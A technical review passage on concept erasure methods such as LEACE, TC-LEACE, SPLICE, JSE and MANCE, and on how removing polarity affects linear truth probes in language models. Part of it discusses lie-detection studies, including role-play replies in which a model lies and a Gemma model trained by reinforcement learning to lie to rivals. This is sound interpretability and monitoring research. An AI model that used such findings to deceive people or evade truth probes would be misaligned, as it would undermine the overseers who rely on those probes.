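A small example shows how these deletions affect a refitted linear probe. Suppose b, t_G and t_P are at right angles, t_G and t_P both have length 1, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction:

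| Deleted direction | Probe refitted on | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Affirmative only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| b | Affirmative only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| t_P | Affirmative only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| None, b or t_P | Both, balanced | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| t_G + t_P | Both, balanced | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Erasing the polarity label does not help a probe trained only on affirmative statements, because that probe never used polarity. It fails on negated statements because it uses t_P. Deleting t_P fixes this failure but lowers the probe's score on affirmative statements from 0.98 to 0.92.

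That drop is a collateral loss of truth signal for someone who will only probe affirmative statements, but not for someone who needs one linear probe for both polarities, since the balanced probe scored 0.92 all along. Fitting the t_P eraser on affirmative statements alone, as in the last row, is a much worse mistake, because later probes then can't distinguish true affirmative statements from false ones.

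Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear probe can recognize polarity and use t_P one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. It could reach 0.98 on both. If an eraser removed all linear and nonlinear information about polarity, t_P would remain, but no probe could use it on balanced data, and the score would fall to 0.92. Erasing the polarity label can therefore reduce the truth signal available to a nonlinear probe even when β is zero and all the directions are at right angles. For Gemma-7B, Bürger and colleagues note that a classifier using both t_G and t_P could be much more accurate than one using t_G alone.

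### A probe that keeps polarity

The truth probe that Bürger and colleagues propose does not erase polarity. They call it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, and it works as follows:

1. Learn t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Learn a polarity direction with logistic regression.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its positions along these two directions.
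4. Train a logistic regression on the two numbers to predict truth.

TTPD leaves out t_P but keeps the polarity direction, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs along t_G. The researchers compared it with ordinary logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that trains without truth labels. The first test used new topics. The second used 104 replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave in role-play scenarios, such as one where an estate agent hides termites. One of the researchers had sorted these replies by hand into clear lies and clearly truthful answers.

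| Probe | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On balanced data, t_P cancels out of the average difference between true and false statements, so the mass-mean probe, like TTPD, points roughly along t_G. Leaving out t_P therefore does not by itself explain the role-play result. Logistic regression can use any feature that helps on the training topics, and its direction separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of only about 0.86. TTPD's direction separated them almost perfectly, and its remaining errors came from the cut-off, which did not carry over to the new setting.

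### The nearest experiments to a direct test

Two steps in the same work come close to erasing polarity. The first is centring, which subtracts each dataset's average activation. Because each dataset contains statements of a single polarity, this removes the average effect of polarity along with that of the topic. This is confound regression, and it leaves the polarity groups with equal averages. Bürger and colleagues learned t_G from centred activations and also trained a logistic regression on them. Both separated true from false statements almost perfectly on topics left out of training.

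The theory predicts this result for datasets in which half the statements are true. But the result is weak evidence, because there is no matching probe trained without centring for comparison. The AUROC within one dataset also can't show an offset between polarities.

The second step deleted both t_G and t_P and refitted the probe. A probe trained on city statements could still separate true from false city statements, but one trained on both polarities of city statements no longer worked on other topics. Adding logical conjunctions ("It is the case both that ...") to the training data restored transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Because this step deliberately removes the general truth signal too, it can't measure the effect of erasing polarity alone. But it shows that a refitted probe can still work on the topic it was trained on after the general truth direction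 is removed, presumably by relying on topic-specific features that correlate with truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They studied activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for true and false claims of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They used LEACE to erase truth for one type, then refitted probes on every type. Accuracy fell to chance on the erased type. Probes for the other types still scored perfectly on their own type, but transferred to only some of the others.

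So the erasure removed signal that several types shared, and only the transfer tests revealed it. If polarity overlaps with t_G in the same way, a truth probe refitted after erasing polarity could keep a perfect score on city statements and get worse on the other types. The analogy is loose, because these erasures targeted truth itself, while a polarity eraser fitted on balanced data would remove truth signal only where the two overlap. The score within a type could also stay perfect even if true and false statements became less separated.

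Ying and colleagues also tested how well the overlap between two probe directions predicts transfer between datasets. The ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in transfer. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations, which amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores, explained 98 percent. The ordinary cosine counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary, so a small cosine between a truth probe and a polarity probe doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

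### The balance shifts between layers

The amount of truth signal in t_P depends strongly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 for their LLaMA3 model, so the two equally prominent directions they found may reflect a stage of the computation rather than a fixed property of the network.

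The shift agrees with a second result from Poulis and colleagues, who trained a probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, they worked on both. The difference |t_G|² − |t_P|² predicts this order, since it is negative while t_P is larger and positive once t_G is larger.

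Their conclusion that early probes mainly capture polarity can't be quite right for this probe. Every statement in its training data was affirmative, so polarity could not have helped it. It more likely detected whether the city and the country match, which is what τp records. The network seems to establish the match first and apply the negation a few layers later.

Poulis and colleagues did not erase anything, but we can roughly estimate the effect of erasure from their measurements. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, deleting t_P at layer 7 would leave true and false affirmative statements with about 46 percent of their separation along these two directions. At layer 12 it would leave about 71 percent, and at later layers even more. The same erasure could look destructive in one study and harmless in another because the researchers chose different layers. Erasing the polarity label on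 balanced data should not have this problem unless b overlaps with t_G, but the measurements don't include the angle between them.

### Disrupting polarity inside the model

Another way to test whether polarity and truth share a subspace is to disrupt one and see how the model's answers change. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false, or can't be determined. The researchers trained 64-dimensional subspaces to carry particular variables, including each sentence's polarity and the relative polarity (whether the two polarities agree).

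They replaced the activation's coordinates in each of these subspaces with those from randomly chosen other examples, instead of deleting the subspaces. They then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from doing the same to random subspaces of equal size. At the end of the claim, scrambling the subspace for either sentence's polarity lowered accuracy by 35.7 to 49.8 percentage points more than the random control did. For relative polarity, the gap was 50.2 to 64.4 points across the end of the claim and the answer position.

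These effects are large, but they are not collateral loss, because judging the claim about John requires knowing which sentence is negated. A model that has lost polarity should fail even if the intervention changed nothing else. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that when the two sentences describe the same event, relative polarity is indistinguishable from the decision between "true" and "false". Scrambling relative polarity is then close to scrambling the target itself. The random subspaces are a fairly weak control because they matched the learned ones in size but not necessarily in variance. The experiment also measured only the model's own answers, so it doesn't show what a refitted probe could still read.

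A result from Qwen3-8B bears on where to erase. On the hardest of the identifying tests, transplanting the subspace for the claim's polarity changed the answer as predicted in 88.1 percent of cases at the end of the claim, but in only 13.3 percent at the position where the model gives its answer. Transplanting the subspace for relative polarity worked in more than 99 percent of cases at both positions. By the time it answers, the model has apparently turned the separate polarities into a comparison, much as t_P gives way to t_G in the city statements. An eraser fitted late may therefore find little raw polarity left to remove, and one aimed at relative polarity would remove the answer.

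### Contrast pairs and the features that survive

CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth in a model without labels, includes a step that erases a related nuisance. It turns a yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", so exactly one is correct. It then trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5.

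The obvious confound is the last word. "Yes" and "No" produce very different activations, so a probe could satisfy the training objective by assigning probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately before training, which includes subtracting each group's average. This is another case of confound regression.

If "Yes" is the right answer to more than half the questions, the normalisation also pushes the "Yes" texts toward "false" relative to the "No" texts. This is the usual side effect of regressing out a confound that is correlated with the labels.

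Giving the two groups equal averages does not remove combinations of the last word with other features. Suppose a random half of the questions contain the word "banana", and the model represents whether exactly one of these is true: the question contains "banana", or the text ends in "No". This combination, called an exclusive or (XOR), has the same average in both groups, so the normalisation does not remove it. A probe that reads it gives the two texts of every pair opposite answers with full confidence. This satisfies the CCS objective perfectly, even though the answer the probe picks for each question depends only on whether the question contains "banana".

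Truth survives the normalisation for the same reason. Whether a text is correct depends on the right answer to the question and on the last word, and neither alone determines it. Erasing every combination that involves the last word would remove the target too. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, τp, likewise combines truth with negation, so it survives when an experimenter erases the polarity label on balanced data.

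EleutherAI, a research group, replaced the normalisation with LEACE in a follow-up method, VINC-S. The method searches for a direction along which scores vary widely between questions, are similar for paraphrases of the same statement, and are opposite for a statement and its negation. It also uses some labeled examples. The team used LEACE to erase information about which text of the pair and which paraphrase an activation came from.

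EleutherAI tested the method on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. It trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether they could detect the truth in harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple difference of means and 0.611 for an earlier unsupervised method. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

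We can't tell from this whether the erasures helped or hurt, because the team reports no comparison with and without them. Their evaluation also subtracts one text's score from the other's within each pair. A constant offset between the texts shifts every difference equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged, so much of what the erasure removes would not have affected the AUROC.

### Lost truth or ambiguous labels

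A truth probe may do badly after an erasure even though the truth signal is intact, because the labels used to fit the probe were not enough to pick out that signal. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

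A probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either the true bit or the answer that the game prescribes, because the two are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival conversations, the opposite labels alone guarantee that the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies detected the true bit in rival conversations with an AUROC of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

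Affirmative statements correspond to the allies in the game. Truth and τp are the same label in affirmative-only data but opposites in negated statements. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, with an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, show the same pattern as the probe in the game. They were detecting τp, which their training labels did not distinguish from truth.

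Aliasing does not always reverse the score. In two of Jayabahu's models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969. In the worked example where t_G and t_P have equal length, the affirmative-only probe scored exactly 0.50 on negated statements without any erasure, so a score at chance does not prove that the truth signal is gone.

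Refitting can make the confusion worse. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally conversations for each variant had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe fitted on a reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Similarly, if a probe is refitted only on affirmative statements after an erasure, it may learn a different mixture of t_G and t_P, and its accuracy on negated statements may change for reasons unrelated to how much truth signal is left. Refitting is still the right test for collateral loss, but it needs training statements of both polarities.

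*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a case of real loss in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Deleting the difference between the average true and the average false activation reduced the accuracy of both CCS and fully supervised probes to about 50 percent. Deleting the direction that CCS had found had little effect, since a new CCS probe was still 91 percent accurate, down from 92. Ambiguity can't explain the supervised probes' failure because they had unambiguous truth labels.

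In the same post, untrained probes were about 75 percent accurate on some easy datasets, because the standard evaluation of CCS lets the experimenter flip all the answers if most are wrong. A CCS probe whose accuracy falls to 75 percent after an erasure may therefore be no better than an untrained one.

Ambiguous labels better explain the well-known failures on negated statements. Those experiments involved no erasure, and adding negated statements to the training data fixed the probes of Bürger and colleagues. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains failures reported elsewhere. Jayabahu's experiment is also limited because the probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples and may have read a retained copy of the prompt, which states the secret bit.

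Erasure can also hurt a probe whose training labels are unambiguous. Erasing polarity on the 80/20 data deletes a direction that includes part of t_G, and a linear probe loses that part no matter how well its labels distinguish truth from polarity. Retraining on all four kinds of statement shows whether the loss came from ambiguous labels or from the erasure itself. If the probe recovers both within each polarity and across them, the original labels were ambiguous. If a linear probe stays below a clean baseline, the erasure removed signal it could have used, though a nonlinear probe may still find some of that signal.

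When the correlation between polarity and truth is 1 or −1, the two are effectively a single label. This happens, for example, if every affirmative statement is true and every negated one is false. The probe's labels then fit polarity as well as they fit truth, and erasing polarity also removes all the truth signal that a linear probe could use on those data. No test on the same statements can tell the two explanations apart.

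## Methods that remove the confound and spare the target

When truth and polarity are not perfectly correlated, an experimenter can choose an eraser that deletes less of the truth signal, or skip erasure and train the probe differently. LEACE and mean projection use only the polarity labels, so they can't separate differences due to polarity from differences due to truth. Most alternatives use both polarity and truth labels.

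### Balancing the data that fit the eraser

The simplest change is to fit LEACE on equal numbers of examples from all four combinations of truth and polarity, then apply the resulting eraser to the full dataset. To avoid dropping data, the experimenter can instead give each combination the same total weight when computing the averages and covariances.

Balancing works because the W-mediated component of the erased direction is proportional to ρ₁ − ρ₀, the difference between true and false statements in the share that are negated. In balanced data, this difference is zero. In the worked example, balancing preserved the whole truth signal, but polarity could still be predicted from truth.

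Balancing doesn't change the angle between the truth and polarity directions, so any loss from geometric overlap remains.

Rare combinations also make the balanced direction noisy. If each combination of chest tube and pneumothorax gets equal weight and has equally strong noise, the 170 radiographs with a tube but no pneumothorax contribute about 81 percent of the sampling error in the erased direction. Cutting every combination down to 170 images would make the estimate even noisier, because only 680 images would remain to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

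Weighting cannot replace a missing combination. Suppose the data contain no false negated statements. The experimenter could still compare true negated statements with true affirmative ones, but in the two-direction model of truth, the difference between them is b − 2t_P. Erasing it would delete part of the polarity-sensitive truth direction. To separate b from t_P, the experimenter also needs false statements of both polarities, or must assume that the network represents truth the same way for both.

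### Erasing within each target class

He and colleagues change the condition that the eraser has to satisfy. LEACE makes the average activations of negated and affirmative statements equal across the whole dataset. Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), makes them equal among true statements and, separately, among false ones. The formula is

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection. P_C projects onto the space spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, where c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between activation and polarity within false and true statements, respectively. TC-LEACE therefore deletes up to two directions. Fitting it requires truth and polarity labels for every item and examples of all four combinations of the two, but the fitted map is the same for every activation and can be applied without labels.

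In the additive model, c₀ and c₁ both point along b, so TC-LEACE deletes only the polarity direction, however strongly the confound correlates with the target. If the network doesn't represent the confound, TC-LEACE deletes at most two noise directions, whereas LEACE would delete the target.

For truth probes, the within-class differences are b − 2t_P for true statements and b + 2t_P for false ones. Together they span b and t_P, so TC-LEACE would delete the polarity-sensitive truth direction along with polarity. On balanced data, this does not hurt a linear probe for both polarities, but it would lower the nonlinear probe's AUROC in the earlier example from 0.98 to 0.92.

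The cost of TC-LEACE is that polarity stays predictable. He and colleagues show that after the erasure

Cov(h′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(h′, W)

so the confound's covariance with the activations is exactly what its association with the target implies.

On the radiographs, TC-LEACE avoided most of the damage that LEACE did:

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
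| Pneumothorax, linear probe, pairs without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the linear pneumothorax score | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The linear probe lost 0.042 of AUROC with TC-LEACE and 0.176 with LEACE, so it kept 90 percent of its AUROC above chance instead of 57 percent. The probe's use of the tube as a shortcut can't explain all of this improvement, because TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on pairs in which neither image shows a tube. With the two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE cut the AUROC loss by about three quarters.

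However, TC-LEACE also removed some of the pneumothorax signal. The probe still lost 0.032 on the pairs without a tube, where losing the tube shortcut could not have hurt it. The pneumothorax and tube directions may overlap, or sampling error may have caused the eraser to delete some of the signal.

The erasure was also incomplete on new patients. The pneumothorax score detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.835, which would have been about 0.78 if the score had been related to tubes only through the diagnosis. Sampling error probably explains part of the gap, since the direction for images without a pneumothorax was estimated from only about 100 images with a tube. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they tested, logistic regression detected tubes among images without a pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.502, compared with 0.564 after LEACE.

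The evidence from the CelebA photographs is weaker. TC-LEACE lowered the average cross-group loss from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, depending on the network. Each of the four reductions was statistically significant on its own, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.039. But He and colleagues had planned twelve tests, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests. The correction raised the p-values to 0.056–0.109, and the hypothesis failed by their own rule.

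This failure is not strong evidence against the method, because most of the 85 attribute pairs are so weakly correlated that LEACE does little damage. Among the most correlated third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss. Among the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, which makes sense because it deletes an extra direction. But He and colleagues present the results for each third as descriptive, so those results don't replace the failed test.

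### Preserving covariance with the target

SPLICE, which He and colleagues and some other later work call SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's requirement that the activations have zero covariance with the confound after erasure. It also requires their covariance with the target to stay exactly the same. Among the maps that meet both requirements, SPLICE picks the one that changes the activations least. Like TC-LEACE, it needs labels for both the confound and the target.

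The two conditions conflict if the target and confound covariances point along the same line, because SPLICE would then have to delete and preserve the same direction. This happens when the correlation is 1 or −1, or when the network doesn't represent the confound, since the confound's covariance then comes entirely from the target.

Near those cases a solution exists, but it distorts the activations. In the worked example, the confound covariance points along (1.6, 2) and the target covariance along (2, 1.6), only 13 degrees apart. SPLICE moves every point parallel to the confound covariance until it reaches a line along the target covariance. The overall averages for true and false statements stay as far apart as before, but the noise along the line has a standard deviation of 4.6, compared with about 1 after LEACE. The signal and the noise grow together, so a refitted probe still scores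 0.64 on the correlated data.

Holstege and colleagues' theorem on refitted probes predicts this. On the radiographs, He and colleagues found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear probes, even though the probes had a small penalty.

SPLICE can help when the experimenter keeps the old probe. It preserves the covariance between any fixed linear probe's score and the target, so the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements doesn't change. SPLICE can also help a regularised probe. After LEACE, the average representations of true and false statements may be so close together that a probe needs large weights to separate them, which the penalty discourages. SPLICE keeps these averages apart, and in tests with regularised probes and frozen language models it usually preserved more of the target than LEACE did. Holstege and colleagues warn that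 SPLICE preserves covariance even when this requires larger edits, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Estimating both sets of directions together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) drops the requirement of linear guardedness. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for directions that belong to the confound and directions that belong to the target, and delete only the confound's. The algorithm works as follows:

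1. Train two logistic regressions at once, one for the confound and one for the target, with weight vectors at right angles to each other.
2. Project out the target's direction and repeat step 1 until no target direction is left.
3. Keep the confound direction found in the last repetition, restore the target directions, and project out the confound direction.
4. Start again from step 1 to look for another confound direction.

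JSE stops searching when a candidate direction fails either of two statistical tests. The direction must predict the confound better than a majority guess does, and better than it predicts the target. INLP uses only the first test, so its second round deleted the truth axis of the 80/20 square. JSE would keep that axis, because the axis predicts polarity 80 percent of the time but truth every time.

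Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the target is whether the bird is a waterbird and the confound is whether the background is water. They fine-tuned an image network on data with a chosen correlation, applied each eraser to its last layer, refitted a linear classifier, and tested it on uncorrelated data. The table gives accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier did worst on:

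| β in the training data | No erasure | LEACE | INLP | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| 0.4 | 83.6% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.7% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 61.1% | 71.8% | 87.8% |

With balanced data, erasing the background neither helped nor hurt, which also suggests that overlap caused little loss here. From β = 0.4 upward, LEACE did more harm than leaving the shortcut in place. At β = 0.8, the classifier with LEACE was 61 percent accurate on landbirds in front of land and 91 percent accurate on landbirds in front of water, compared with 98 and 77 percent without erasure. Erasure had reversed the classifier's dependence on the background, as the theory predicts.

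JSE lost almost nothing at any correlation, so the network's last layer must have contained enough information to recognize the birds without the background, even after fine-tuning on correlated data.

JSE's main weakness is that it assumes the target and confound directions are perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues argue that in a high-dimensional space the method can still find perpendicular directions that capture most of each concept, but this isn't guaranteed. On MultiNLI sentence pairs, with exclamation marks as the confound, JSE did only about as well as LEACE, which they suspect is because fine-tuning BERT had made the two concepts overlap.

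In another test on MultiNLI, they trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to use the marks, and then applied each eraser. Every eraser except JSE lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that JSE can spare the target, but it doesn't show that JSE removed the confound completely. A probe could still use any directions that failed the second test.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

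MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, needs no target labels. It is meant for cases where the experimenter doesn't know which other concepts an erasure might damage. It rests on the hypothesis that activations from real inputs occupy a small, structured region of activation space, and that edits which stay in this region do less damage. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the nearest natural activations to the one being edited, and use principal component analysis to estimate the directions in which they vary.
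2. Take the direction that most changes a small neural network's prediction of the confound, and keep only the part that lies along those natural directions, with more weight on the ones that vary most.
3. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to its neighbors.

The method retrains the neural network every eight rounds because a new network may find information that the old one missed. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and another projection that reduces differences in covariance between the confound groups.

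Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three confounds (sycophancy, gender and safety), for a total of 39 settings. They measured leftover confound as a new MLP's accuracy above a majority guess, and damage as the drop in accuracy on another concept, such as profession when erasing gender. For each limit on damage, the table gives the average leftover confound in percentage points, with the number of settings that stayed within the limit in brackets:

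| Method | Damage up to 1 point | Up to 3 points | Up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the natural-region constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) |

LEACE and INLP leave so much of the confound because they target only linear information. The unconstrained version in the last row is a more useful comparison, since it uses the same preprocessing as MANCE++ and also guides its edits with a neural network. It left more of the confound and exceeded the one-point limit in 19 of the 39 settings, compared with 6 for MANCE++. It also used one step size for every activation, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the choice of direction.

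These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For methods that run in rounds, Avitan and colleagues used the same test data to pick the round with the least leftover confound and to report the result. LEACE runs only once, so it gains nothing from this choice. They also count any loss of accuracy on the other concept as damage, even if the probe for that concept had used the confound as a shortcut.

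Strong correlation remains a problem for MANCE. Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies that Avitan and colleagues used to test gender erasure, and MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance in only 3 of 13 models when at most one point of damage was allowed. With up to five points allowed, it did so in 12. When erasing facial attributes from image embeddings, it stayed within a three-point limit for all 40 attributes when the other concepts were weakly correlated with them, but for only 34 when the correlation was strong.

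The theory gives a reason to expect this. The neural network that guides the edits trains on correlated data, so it can use truth to predict polarity, and the edits may then remove truth signal even when the edited activations stay among natural ones. If the edits made the activations independent of polarity, Zhao and Gordon's bound would limit the accuracy of every probe on the correlated data. MANCE could not avoid that loss, though it can avoid unnecessary damage.

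MANCE is also slower. In one test it took about eight minutes on a current data-center chip, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

### Training the probe without erasure

Erasure can't add information. An affine eraser followed by a linear probe is equivalent to a linear probe on the original activations that gives no weight to the deleted directions. Erasing therefore helps a refitted linear probe only if training on the original activations would have produced worse weights, for example because the data are correlated or scarce.

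An experimenter who has enough examples of all four combinations to fit a balanced eraser can train the probe on those examples instead. This works as well as balanced erasure in the worked example, and better in the earlier example where the two directions have length 2 and meet at 45 degrees (an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.84).

The probe with the higher score still depends somewhat on polarity. In the 45-degree example, truth shifts the unerased probe's score by 1.9 standard deviations and negation shifts it by 0.9. Balanced training removes the benefit of using polarity as a shortcut, but it doesn't make the score the same for both polarities. An experimenter who needs equal scores must erase the polarity direction or penalize the difference during training.

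How the penalty compares the groups matters as much as the choice of eraser. Suppose the training loss penalizes the squared difference between the average scores of negated and affirmative statements. If the averages cover all statements, a very large penalty forces the probe to ignore b + βa, which gives the same probe as training after LEACE, with the same collateral loss. If the penalty compares them separately among true and among false statements, a very large penalty gives the same linear probe as TC-LEACE. Unlike complete erasure, a moderate penalty allows a compromise between accuracy and dependence on polarity.

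Other objectives change how much each item counts. Group-weighted training gives every combination of target and confound the same total weight, and group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) minimizes the loss on whichever combination currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the items the first got wrong. JTT needs no confound labels for training, because a model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail on items that go against the correlation.

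Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with these three approaches and describe it as the first concept-removal method to be competitive with them on all the datasets. Group-weighted training uses the same labels as JSE and is simpler, so an experimenter who only wants an accurate probe has little reason to start with erasure. Holstege and colleagues recommend JSE mainly for interpretability, where the aim is to control which concepts a model uses.

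They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that a second classifier can't predict the confound from it. On Waterbirds with β = 0.8, the classifier trained this way recognized 71 percent of landbirds in front of water, compared with 77 percent without removal. They attribute the poor results to background information that remained after training. Penalizing the confound during training is therefore not automatically better than using an eraser.

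For truth probes, the simplest version of this approach is to train on true and false examples of both affirmative and negated statements, as TTPD does. More varied statements can also weaken shortcuts such as topic or sentence length, which an eraser can't target unless they are labeled.
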